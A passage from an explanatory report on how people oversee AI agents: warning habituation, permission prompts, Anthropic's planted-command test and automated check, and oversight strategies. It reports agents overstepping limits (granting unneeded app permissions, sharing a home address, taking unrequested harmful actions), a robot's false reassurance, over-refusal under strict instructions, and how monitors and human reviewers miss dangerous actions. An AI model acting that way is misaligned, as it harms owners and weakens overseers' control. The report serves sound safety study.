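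These are opinions about scenarios, not measurements of what users catch. If they are right, an owner's experience will be a particularly poor guide to severe failures, which are both rare and easy to miss. The failures owners notice are mostly an agent wasting time or buying the wrong thing.

Mittal and colleagues also cite research by Pochampally and colleagues on "delegation regret", in which users often regretted delegating when an agent exceeded its authority, even if they rated the result as successful.

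### Cutting back in the right place

Users can easily rely on an agent too much before its first severe failure, because a clean record looks like stronger evidence of reliability than it is. After the failure, they may make the mistake of giving up on the agent altogether or of soon returning to their old habits. Calibrated reliance would mean delegating less of the kind of task that failed and continuing to delegate the rest.

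Suppose the agent fails in 1 of 5,000 grocery orders and 1 of 100 sales, and each failure costs the owner $300. Each delegated errand saves three minutes, worth $1 at $20 an hour. The expected loss is 6 cents for a grocery order and $3 for a sale, so on average the owner gains 94 cents by delegating a grocery order but loses $2 by delegating a sale. An owner with 20 grocery orders and one sale a month could respond to a failed sale in several ways.

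| Response | Average gain or loss per month |
|---|---|
| Stop delegating anything | $0 |
| Carry on as before | +$16.80 |
| Delegate groceries only | +$18.80 |
| Delegate both, with a question before each sale | +$19.44 |

The last row assumes that a ten-second question stops 90% of the failed sales. An owner who gives up the agent avoids the losing sales but forfeits the gains from groceries, while one who carries on keeps those gains but still loses $2 on an average sale. In this example, carrying on is the cheaper mistake. If a severe failure cost $3,000, carrying on would be the more expensive mistake, with an average loss of $21 a month, while delegating only groceries would still gain $8.

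In practice, it is hard to tell what kind of errand has failed. When Muse gave away Robb's address, the problem could have been specific to Marketplace, or it could have extended to any conversation with strangers or any task under a standing permission. Robb disconnected Muse from most of his apps, so he seems to have reduced his reliance on it generally. The same AI model handles all those apps, so its failure to ask first in one is some evidence that it will fail to ask in another. It is much weaker evidence that the agent can't fill a grocery cart, since Tang and colleagues found only a weak link between models' skill at everyday phone tasks and whether they chose the safe action.

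After a failure, users should therefore distrust every function that its cause could affect, but no others. The people in the smoke-filled building apparently drew too narrow a lesson. Leading someone to a meeting room and pointing to an exit are different tasks, but both depend on the robot's navigation. Muir and Moray's operators came closer to the right pattern. When one function of an automatic component failed, they also distrusted that component's other function, but not independent components in the plant.

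*Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) had people bet on a robot before and after watching a video, which for some of them showed the robot failing. It found weak evidence that the type of failure mattered. The score derived from the bets fell by 3.4 points after a "slip" and 2.5 after a "lapse", but hardly changed after one "mistake". One participant bet against the robot because it had failed "a task very similar to this one". This reasoning is harder to apply to a phone agent, because errands that look similar may not fail for the same reason.

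### Apologies and other repairs

After a failure, the agent or its maker may try to regain the owner's trust. Robinette and colleagues tested this with the robot that had taken a detour. The robot apologised or promised to do better, either when it reached the meeting room or later, during the emergency.

Neither an apology nor a promise significantly increased the share of participants who followed the robot when it gave the message straight after the detour. When it gave either message during the emergency instead, about the same share followed it as followed a robot that had made no detour. The researchers concluded that a robot should wait to apologize until the next time someone has to decide whether to trust it. The evidence for waiting is stronger for promises than for apologies, because the effects of early and late apologies did not differ significantly. The researchers excluded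 the 29% of participants who failed a check on what the robot had told them, so the results apply to people who noticed the message.

A third message, "This exit is closer", also worked. It was false, since the robot's exit and the marked one were about equally far away, but participants did not check. All three messages restored people's confidence without making the robot any better at finding its way, so a maker of phone agents that copied the technique could easily increase overreliance.

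Acknowledging a mistake can also help the user. In Tabatabaei and colleagues' study, some robots said that something might have gone wrong and asked the participant to fix it if necessary. Others named the error and corrected it where possible. People rated both kinds more highly than robots that simply carried on. Even the first kind, which corrected nothing, alerted the participant to a possible problem. Similarly, an agent that admits it may have sent a message to the wrong person gives its owner a chance to check, provided it doesn't raise so many false alarms that the owner stops reading them.

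Promises can also backfire. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an experiment by Nesset and colleagues in which trust fell further when a robot promised to improve and then failed again than when it made no response to its first failure. When failures are rare, however, an empty promise may go unexposed for a long time. If the 0.2% agent promises to do better and nothing else changes, its owner will probably see no severe failure in the next 100 errands, and may well credit the promise.

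An owner can judge a specific change much sooner. If the maker announces that the agent will always ask before it sends a home address, the owner can list a cheap item for sale, have a friend ask where to collect it, and see whether the agent asks for approval. One successful test doesn't prove that the agent will always ask. Software that blocks the agent from sending the address without approval would be better still, since it would also protect owners who had gone back to their old habits.

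## Browser warnings and app permissions: what repetition does to attention

An agent that always asks before sending a home address protects the user only if the user reads the question. Browsers and phones have long shown similar prompts, such as whether to open a suspicious website or let an app use the microphone, and researchers have recorded millions of people's responses. Nearly all of this evidence predates phone agents, but a confirmation prompt interrupts people much as the older warnings did.

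### Not noticing and not bothering

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something that repeats. Someone who moves next to a railway line, for example, stops hearing the trains. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains habituation with a theory from 1970. In this theory, a person forms a mental model of a stimulus at the first exposure, then unconsciously compares later exposures with the model and responds less to those that match. A rest or a change in the stimulus partly restores the response.

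Habituation is different from deciding that a warning isn't worth reading. Someone who skips cookie notices on purpose knows why, and would presumably read one that mentioned their bank account, while a habituated person may not see that this notice differs from the last fifty. Vance and colleagues also distinguish habituation from habit, which is a learned action, such as moving a thumb to "Confirm" whenever a box appears. All three can produce the same tap, so you can't tell from a log of approvals which one caused it.

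Vance and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment in which Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed people a dialog many times in quick succession, then changed its contents without telling them. Only 14% recognised the change immediately. In a follow-up, showing the dialog more often cut the share who recognised the change by about two-thirds. An owner who has approved fifty harmless replies to buyers could likewise approve the fifty-first without noticing that it contains a home address.

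### Permission screens on Android

In 2011, Android listed an app's permissions once, just before installation, and the user could accept them all or cancel. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users, recruited through advertisements inside apps, to find out whether people read the list. Of these users, 17.5% said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app.

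Because people tend to exaggerate their caution in surveys, the researchers also asked 25 people to install a coupon app on their own phones and describe what they were doing as they went. Of the 24 they could classify, four looked at the permissions, ten didn't know the permissions list existed, and ten knew about it but didn't look. Three of those last ten said they used to look but had stopped. One woman had gradually become less concerned about sharing her location because so many apps requested it. This could have been habituation or a considered decision, and she may not have known which.

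Paying attention to the list would not have been enough, because few people understood it. Only 8 of 302 survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed. In the interviews, 9 of 25 participants correctly said whether an app they already used could send text messages without their knowledge. The list showed only what an app could do, so users had to know which of Android's 134 permissions were missing to work out what it couldn't do. Robb had a similar problem with Muse, because "always allow" didn't specify the permission's limits.

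Still, five of the 25 participants could describe apps they had refused because of permissions. Felt and colleagues suggested that such a minority might protect everybody else by writing reviews, which 22 of the 25 read before installing. This doesn't carry over well to phone agents, because thousands of people install the same app, but only one person receives the prompt about sending a particular address to a particular buyer.

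### 25 million browser warnings

Browser warnings did much better. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) studied 25.4 million warnings shown in Firefox and Chrome in the spring and early summer of 2013, and counted how often people continued past them. The users had agreed to share data with the browsers' makers and were browsing as usual.

| Warning | Continued in Firefox | Continued in Chrome |
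|---|---|---|
| Site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Browser can't verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The first two kinds of warning were almost always right, so these figures come close to overreliance rates. People turned back from 77% to 93% of the malicious sites. The third kind, the certificate warning, often appears because a harmless site is set up incorrectly, so many of the people who continued past it were probably right to do so.

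People clicked through Firefox's certificate warning 33.0% of the time and Chrome's 70.2% of the time, a large gap for two warnings about the same problem. The number of clicks required may not explain it. Firefox's certificate warning took three clicks to get past and Chrome's took one, but Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to Firefox's one, and people still got past Chrome's more often. Akhawe and Felt suspect that people decide once and that further clicks then make little difference. If so, adding a second "Are you sure?" to an agent's confirmation prompt would probably do little.

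Some of the gap came from differences in what the browsers counted. Chrome blocked certain important sites outright when it couldn't verify them, so its users had no chance to heed a warning there. That could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points. Firefox also remembered exceptions, so it didn't repeat a warning for a site the user had already chosen to visit. Someone who turned back from one faulty site and visited another nine times would have a clickthrough rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome for the same behaviour.

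The design of a warning also affected whether people heeded it. Firefox's certificate warning showed a policeman and had the word "untrusted" in its title. Google later redesigned Chrome's warning to steer people more strongly toward the safe choice, and the share who turned back rose from 37% to 62%.

Chrome's users clicked through the most common certificate error 82% of the time, and about half of those who did so took no more than 1.7 seconds. They clicked through the rarer warning about an expired certificate 57% of the time and took longer over it. Akhawe and Felt read the difference in speed as a sign of fatigue, but they also note that people who know a site may sensibly hesitate because an expired certificate surprises them. Other evidence also suggests that users exercise judgement. In *Your Reputation Precedes You*, Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues found that people's browsing history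 affected how often they ignored Chrome's malware warnings. If nobody read the warnings, their history with a site should have made little difference.

Browsers show malware warnings only when they have found something suspicious, so the encouraging figures for those warnings may not apply to an agent's confirmation prompts. An agent shows a prompt whenever it reaches a payment or a message, and nearly all of those payments and messages are fine. Users therefore learn that the prompt seldom matters, which is closer to what people learned from Android's permission screens.

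### Measuring the decline

*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, used brain scans to measure habituation directly. Activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and fell further after that.

Vance and colleagues followed the decline over a five-day working week. Each day, fifteen people spent about half an hour in a scanner while a camera tracked their eyes. They saw 40 warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how severe each one was. Half the warnings always looked the same, while the rest changed between appearances, with an added symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom.

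On average, people's eyes came to rest on 9.1 points of a warning on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention recovered only partly overnight. For the changing warnings, attention fell more slowly, both within a day and across the week.

Looking less doesn't necessarily lead to worse decisions, because a glance may be enough for someone who already knows the right answer. The second experiment therefore measured the decisions people made on their own phones. For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked three apps every weekday from an online store that the researchers had secretly built. The store listed each app's permissions before installation. The researchers told the students to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data, and confirmed with a quiz that the students knew these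 four permissions.

At the start, students rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same warning design rejected 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing rejected 76%. The store used 16 designs for the second group, half of them animated, and switched to a new set of four every four days.

These catch rates fell even though the students knew exactly what to look for and had seen only about five warnings a day. The changing design prevented roughly two-thirds of the decline. In the study's statistical model, each further warning lowered the odds of a rejection by about 2.7% with the fixed design and 1.2% with the changing one. If that continued, the catch rate with the changing design would also fall to 55% after about seven weeks. The study ended after three weeks, so the decline might have levelled off later, or the novelty might have worn off sooner.

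Another possible explanation for the decline is that students learned they could safely ignore the warnings, because nothing bad happened when they installed a risky app. Vance and colleagues reply that nothing bad happened to the group with changing warnings either, yet that group kept rejecting most risky apps. This is a good argument that attention explains the difference between the groups. But both groups could have been learning that the warnings were safe to ignore, so attention may not explain the whole fall from 87% to 55%.

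The analysis also covered only the risky apps, so it can't show whether an animated warning also made students refuse harmless apps more often, which would be underreliance. Of the warnings the students saw, 37% listed a risky permission. The owner of an agent that fails severely in 2 of 1,000 errands would see a bad prompt far less often, so the low-prevalence effect would probably add to habituation.

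Changing the look of a phone agent's prompts could create a risk that it did not create in the app store. People recognise a genuine request partly by its appearance, so if genuine requests look different every week, a scammer's imitation will be harder to spot. It may be safer to keep the frame constant and make the unusual part stand out, for instance by showing a new delivery address in large type above the old one. None of these studies tested this design.

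### Herley's defence of ignoring warnings

Herley (2009) argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that people are right to ignore most security advice, because following it takes everyone effort every day but benefits only the few who would otherwise have become victims.

If a scam catches 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours, the average loss is six minutes per user per year, or just under one second a day. Any precaution that takes longer than that uses more time than it saves, even if it works perfectly. Herley estimated that if people spent a minute a day reading web addresses to avoid fake sites, their time would be worth about a hundred times as much as all the losses from such sites. Banks refunded most of the money that thieves took online. As far as Herley could determine, every certificate warning that users saw was a false alarm.

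This applies the checking rule to a whole population, and the arithmetic is hard to fault. The weakness is that Herley treats the harm people currently suffer as the most that advice could prevent. People already take some precautions, and the harm would be greater if they all stopped. In the browser data, for example, users turned back from most of the malicious sites they nearly visited, so the losses that occur while people heed warnings are a poor measure of what the warnings are worth.

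The argument can still hold when the loss is severe. If the scam costs each victim a hundred times as much but has a hundredth as many victims, the justified effort is still just under one second a day. If a phone agent's failures cost one user in 10,000 $5,000 each year, the expected annual loss is 50 cents per user, which is worth 90 seconds of attention at $20 an hour. For someone who gives the agent one errand a day, that is a quarter of a second per errand, less than it takes to read a line of text.

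But if nearly all of that loss comes from payments to new recipients, and the user makes three of those a year, the same 90 seconds allow half a minute for each. Herley's reasoning then supports asking the user about those payments, though it still counts against asking about every errand.

Users also can't rely on bank refunds as easily when an agent makes the mistake. Google tells Gemini's users that they are responsible for its mistakes, and a bank can't undo the disclosure of an address. A household that would struggle to survive a $5,000 loss also has reason to take more care than the average loss suggests.

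Habituation and Herley's argument are both reasons to show fewer prompts, but they differ on whether redesigning the prompts would also help. A new design can win back some attention if people have stopped seeing the prompt. But if they have correctly judged that reading it isn't worth the effort, a more striking design just demands more effort for the same small benefit, and the maker should instead remove the prompts that hardly ever matter.

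### When the agent presses "Allow"

Android has since moved many permission requests from installation to the moment an app first needs access. An agent will encounter those dialogs in the middle of tasks. If it answers them itself, the permissions granted don't depend on how attentive its owner is.

*"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (August 2026) tested how four AI models respond to permission requests as each carried out 67 tasks in five Android apps, such as setting an alarm or looking up a contact. A permission dialog appeared at the third step. Each task had four versions. In one, the task required the permission, as when the clock app asked to send notifications so that the alarm could sound. In the other three it didn't, as when the clock app asked for the microphone so that the user could stop alarms by voice. Three outside experts agreed that an agent should refuse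 the unneeded requests or leave them to the user.

The researchers then repeated the test with an added instruction to ask, before granting anything, whether the task actually required it.

| Model | Needed permissions granted | Unneeded permissions granted | Needed, with the reminder | Unneeded, with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 69.2% | 94.0% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 95.5% | 56.1% | 92.6% | 18.2% |
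| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 74.2% | 26.8% | 68.2% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5 | 67.6% | 25.6% | 34.9% | 2.6% |

Two of the models granted most of the unneeded permissions. Repetition can't be the reason, because each task contained only one dialog. The task strongly influenced whether the models granted a request. In one comparison, the calendar app asked for the user's contacts to share playlists, which makes little sense. The models granted this in 6 of 41 trials while playing music but in 43 of 56 while creating a calendar event. When a music app made a request during the calendar task, the models never granted it in 32 trials, although they granted the same request 26 times when it came from the calendar app.

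The reminder greatly reduced unneeded permission grants by Gemini and Qwen, with little loss of needed ones. For GPT-5, it nearly eliminated unneeded grants but also halved needed ones. A stricter four-step instruction cut unneeded grants to between 0% and 1.5%, but it also cut needed ones to between 16% and 53%. An agent that refuses this often would stop many alarms from sounding.

Here d in the checking rule is zero, and the owner may never learn that there was a dialog. After the errand, the clock app still has microphone access that the owner didn't give, and it keeps that access until someone revokes it.

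The researchers created the dialogs themselves and used one experimental agent system, so the percentages don't apply directly to Gemini on a Pixel or to any other product. A commercial agent may hand such dialogs to its user. Some people would also want to stop their alarm by voice and would find the "unneeded" permission convenient. The study's strongest result is that the models' answers depended heavily on which app was asking and what the agent was doing, so an owner can't safely assume that an agent that has refused a request once will refuse it again.

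*"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* proposes, but does not implement, a separate layer of software that would intercept permission requests, approve the well-understood, low-risk ones and pass the rest to the user.

### Predicting what the user would say

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that learns from a user's earlier answers to permission requests and then answers new ones on the user's behalf. They argue that an agent needs so many pieces of personal data that asking about each would defeat the agent's purpose and wear the user out.

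First they asked 205 people recruited online to imagine training a personal assistant and to decide which data it could share in scenarios involving health, finance, entertainment and other matters. The participants' choices depended on the context of the exchange, the kind of data and how much they cared about privacy in general. Within a context, people were fairly consistent and often agreed with one another. They also made mistakes, either allowing the assistant to share more data than a task required or withholding data it needed.

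The assistant combines a language model, which extends the pattern in a few of the user's past decisions to new kinds of data, with a component that uses the choices of people who gave similar answers. It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. With no history from the user, accuracy was 66.9%, and answers from one to four earlier requests improved it by 10.8%. When the assistant answered only where it was most confident, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it made no prediction for many decisions.

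At 85.1% accuracy, about 15 of every 100 automatic decisions would differ from what the user would have chosen. That may be acceptable for a music app's access to listening history, since the user avoids being asked, but it isn't for a medical record. Even the 94.4% setting would get 56 of every 1,000 decisions wrong, and the user would never see the high-confidence mistakes.

The assistant also learns from users' past choices, some of which were mistakes. If a user habitually approves requests without reading them, an assistant that predicts that user's choices accurately will approve them too. Wu and colleagues collected answers about imagined situations, where people had a reason to think about each question, whereas a history from a real phone would contain more taps made in 1.5 seconds.

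Prediction could still reduce habituation if it were used only to remove routine questions. A maker could let software decide about playlists and calendar entries but require it to ask the owner before the agent shares a home address or a medical record, however confident the prediction. The owner would then see fewer prompts, and a larger share of them would be worth reading.

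## A test of permission prompts with 1,053 paid testers

Programmers who work with AI agents can face confirmation prompts all day. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, originally asked users for permission before it changed a file or ran a command (a typed instruction to the computer, such as one to start a program or delete a folder). On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on most of its plans would stop asking by default. To justify the change, it published an experiment on how often people refuse commands they should refuse.

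### One dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and approved or refused an agent's requests. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the one the agent had asked to run. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

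Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command and the other 910 approved it. The 95% confidence interval for the refusal rate is about 12% to 16%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Part of the drop is probably habituation. But the people who got through 50 prompts may have been fast clickers to begin with, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when each tester saw the planted command. Habituation during the session also can't explain why 83% of the dangerous commands got through early on. The students in Vance and colleagues' app-store study rejected 87% of risky apps at first, but they knew which four permissions to look for, while the testers had to recognise the danger for themselves, as a phone owner would.

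Anthropic also ran the same commands through its automated check, a separate AI model that reviews an action before it happens and blocks it if it looks harmful. The check blocked 937 of them, or 89%, and did equally well in long and short sessions. It blocked 800 commands that people had approved and let through 6 that people had refused. The other figures in this table were calculated by subtraction.

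| | Person refused | Person approved |
|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 |

If each command had needed approval from both the person and the check, they would have stopped 943, only 6 more than the check did alone. People refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of the 116 that it missed, presumably because those were harder to recognise as dangerous. So a person who backs up the check adds even less protection than you would expect from the overall refusal rate of 13.6%.

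### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Anthropic introduced the experiment by noting that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Careful users could also produce these approval rates. If 2 of 1,000 prompts are for harmful commands, a perfect reviewer would approve 998, which is more than the 970 approved by users with a 97% approval rate. Those users' 30 refusals might include both harmful commands or neither, so the approval rate doesn't show how many harmful commands they caught. The rise from 93% to 97% is equally hard to interpret, because users may have become more careless or the agent may have requested fewer foolish actions.

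When experimenters plant a harmful command, they know the user should refuse it, so they can count every approval as an error. Without planting, they would have to record more than half a million prompts to collect 1,053 harmful ones if 2 in every 1,000 were harmful.

The approvals still don't show why testers gave them. Some testers may have rubber-stamped commands without reading them. Others may have read the commands without understanding them, or decided that nothing in a test environment was worth protecting. Anthropic didn't publish response times, which would have helped to separate these cases. But people don't understand commands any less after 50 prompts, so unless fast clickers account for the whole fall from 17% to 5%, at least some testers had stopped examining what they approved.

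Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude submits for approval, compared with 3% of single actions. A plan covers what to do, which people tend to decide for themselves. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions on what to do and 20% of those on how to do it. Someone who asked for a bigger button can see from a plan that the agent wants to redesign the page, but may have no opinion on which command it uses to move a file.

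But the 39% figure has the same weakness as the 97% figure. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and without knowing how many plans were bad, we can't tell whether they rejected the right ones.

Many users had already arranged to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without a prompt. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed any command. Another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad, such as one allowing any Python program, which could also delete a folder. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off.

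These are standing permissions like the one Robb gave Muse, and they may not reflect what the user wants. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise makers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because users may approve out of fatigue. A phone agent that offered "always allow" after the fifth approval in a row could be making that mistake.

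People who are careful about an agent's work aren't necessarily careful about its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. An action can cause harm that doesn't show up in the code, such as exposing a password. Similarly, a phone owner could read every email draft but approve a request for access to their contacts without thinking about it.

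Developers in the survey who knew of security incidents or worrying practices were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who knew of none. This may be because heavy users hear of more incidents and also have more prompts to get through. The sample wasn't representative and the answers were self-reported, but people seldom exaggerate their own carelessness. The result gives little reason to hope that a list of possible mistakes, such as the one on Google's help page, will make owners read prompts more carefully.

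### Other people's files

The testers had nothing of their own to lose. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners' scrutiny depends partly on an action's consequences, so the testers might have looked harder at a command that could delete their own work. But they also knew someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful. The lack of personal risk probably mattered more, in which case 13.6% is too low for people whose own files are at risk, but the experiment can't show by how much.

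Anthropic also has some evidence from real work. An AI model graded the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, using only data that users had agreed to share. Among these flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. "Serious" meant at least as bad as deleting rows from a company's live database.

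Users chose which mode to work in, and some may have kept the prompts on for their riskiest work, as Anthropic advises. Those sessions would have had more opportunities for serious harm, which alone could produce the gap. The gap therefore doesn't establish that people also guard their own files poorly.

Anthropic was also arguing for a product decision. It built the check, commissioned the study and published the results in the announcement. It has a commercial reason to remove prompts too, because an agent that doesn't stop to ask gets more done. In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. But Willison points out that the check would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

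An experiment by Yan, summarised by Salerno and colleagues, provides some independent support for the finding on human reviewers. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. A human had explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done.

Because each tester saw only one planted command, the experiment measures the average catch rate but not how much it varies between people. Perhaps one tester in seven would catch nearly every dangerous command, in which case a maker could identify those users and rely on them to review their own prompts. Or perhaps everyone catches about one in seven, in which case nobody's approval offers much protection.

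Anthropic also didn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused or the check blocked in this experiment, so the underreliance rate is unknown for both. Anthropic says that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, include a block, and calls this evidence that the check is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. That figure has the same problem as the 97%, because it doesn't show how many of the blocks were correct.

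Harmful commands were probably also more common in the experiment than in ordinary use. One in 50 prompts is 2%, ten times the rate of severe failures in the errand example. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer.

Phone owners differ from these testers in ways that could raise or lower the catch rate. A command can be hard to decipher even for a programmer, while anyone can understand "Send your home address to this buyer?" Phone owners are also likely to see fewer prompts in a day. But the testers were at work and paid to be attentive, while a phone owner may be distracted, for example when getting off a bus.

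### Anthropic's advice for high-stakes work

In August, Anthropic still advised users to review the agent's actions themselves, rather than rely on the check, "for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure", the live systems a business runs on. Its earlier post also warned that the check was not a "drop-in replacement for careful human review" of such systems.

This advice concerns a different task from the one in the experiment, where testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands while answering a stream of mostly routine prompts. The experiment didn't measure how well people examine a single change to a customer database when they know what could go wrong.

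On 22 October, Anthropic announced that the check would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic acknowledges that its published data cover only Claude Code. The 89% may not carry over to other apps, where a harmful action might be an email to the wrong cousin, because the check may not have the information about the user's family needed to recognise the mistake.

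### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Approving individual actions is only one way to supervise an agent. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. In this study, a turn is the work between the user's message and the agent's next stop.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which every action gets automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
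| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic reads this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic concluded that good oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters", and argued that requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

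The August experiment supports the second half of that argument, since people who approved every action caught very little. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, also provides independent evidence that users of coding agents stay involved. People interrupted the agent 3.5% to 5.2% of the time and corrected it after about 46% of prompts.

It is less clear that experienced users oversee the agent better. They may interrupt more partly because more of them use automatic approval. A user who sees a prompt can object by refusing it, but once approval is automatic, the user has to interrupt the agent instead. Interruptions would then rise even if nobody watched more closely. Anthropic mentions other possible explanations, including that experienced users take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

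The experienced users may also be unusual. The study covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study was published in February had averaged about five a day. People who used the agent this often may have preferred to let it run from the start.

Users' reasons for interrupting Claude don't have much to do with safety either. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, users had enough help to continue alone or wanted to do the next step themselves. Some corrections may have prevented harm, but the study didn't count harmful actions, so it can't show what share of them users caught.

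Interruptions are also rare. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without intervening. Anthropic later counted about ten actions per prompt on average, so nine interruptions per 100 turns would be roughly nine per 1,000 actions.

Users who stay involved in a decision may still not form an independent view. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professionals analyse data with a coding agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. For each of four decisions in the analysis, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts chose the agent's preferred option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned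 the agent. Neither option was wrong, so this wasn't overreliance in the sense of accepting an error.

For programming, letting the agent run and correcting it afterwards may still be a good use of attention because, as Anthropic notes, people can test and review software before releasing it. Most of the objections in *SWE-chat* came after the agent had finished its turn, which is early enough to fix a faulty program but too late if the agent has sent someone's home address. Automatic approval reduces oversight of irreversible actions unless the user happens to be watching at the right moment or something else blocks the action.

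Irreversible actions may be rare enough for an agent to ask permission before each one. Anthropic had an AI model classify nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The share is probably higher for phone agents, because much of what they do is place orders and send messages.

### What ten seconds of checking are worth

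The experiment measured a catch rate, which the errand example lacked. Applying that rate to phones is an assumption, because the testers were reading commands in a coding tool and nobody has run the same test on phone owners.

In the $300 example, a perfect check saves 60 cents per errand, and ten seconds of the owner's time cost 5.6 cents.

| Catch rate | Saved per errand | Gain or loss after the cost of checking |
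|---|---|---|
| 17% (early in a session) | 10.2 cents | +4.6 cents |
| 13.6% (average) | 8.2 cents | +2.6 cents |
| 5% (after 50 or more prompts) | 3 cents | −2.6 cents |

The check breaks even at a catch rate of about 9.3%, which lies between the early and late figures, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much the owner's catch rate falls with repetition. An owner who gets six requests per grocery delivery, as one Gemini order could involve, reaches 50 prompts on the ninth delivery. With one errand a day and one request per errand, that takes about seven weeks. Spreading the prompts out should help because attention partly recovers overnight, but the students in Vance and colleagues' study got worse even at about five warnings a day.

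Somebody who has answered 50 prompts probably doesn't spend ten seconds on the next one. A 1.5-second glance costs 0.8 cents and is worthwhile even at a 5% catch rate. Spending another 8.5 seconds to read the prompt properly is worthwhile only if it raises the catch rate by at least about 8 percentage points. Anthropic published no catch rates by reading time, so we can't tell from the experiment whether it does.

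If an automated check worked as well on phone errands as it did on the planted commands, it would save 53 cents per errand without taking any of the owner's time, leaving aside any correct errands it blocked. Severe failures would fall from 2 to 0.22 per 1,000 errands, and a human check that caught all the rest would save another 6.6 cents per errand. But people caught only about 5% of the commands that the automated check missed. At that rate, the owner's ten seconds of checking would save a third of a cent per errand, and would be worth spending only if a severe failure cost nearly $5,000.

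## Approving plans, watching, or being asked: experiments on overseeing agents

The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment judged an agent's actions one at a time. A phone's owner could instead approve a plan at the start, watch the agent work, or do something else until it asks a question. Researchers have tested all three, mostly in web browsers or simulations and mostly in single sessions. Their results show how people oversee an agent that is new to them, but not how they oversee one that has ordered their groceries correctly for three months.

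### Four strategies on live websites

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, compared four oversight strategies by having 48 people supervise an agent on live websites. The strategies differed in delegation structure, which is how the work passes from the person to the agent (for instance, through a plan), and engagement level, which is how involved the person stays while the agent does the work.

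The researchers measured separately how often the agent took a problematic action and how often people corrected one once it was visible. The agent took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but people using those strategies did not become correspondingly better at stopping the ones that still occurred. The choice of strategy affected whether people encountered a problematic action more reliably than it affected whether they stopped it.

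That can still help a lot, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an agent does something harmful in 30 of 100 errands and users stop 40% of those actions, which leaves 18. A strategy that halves the harmful actions would leave 9, even if users got no better at stopping them. Users would have to stop 70% to get the same result without any change in what the agent does.

The experiment could easily have missed moderate differences in how well people intervened, because it compared four strategies with 48 people and used websites that can change from day to day. No strategy scored best on all of the participants' ratings. The clearest differences were in trust, and they depended on the context.

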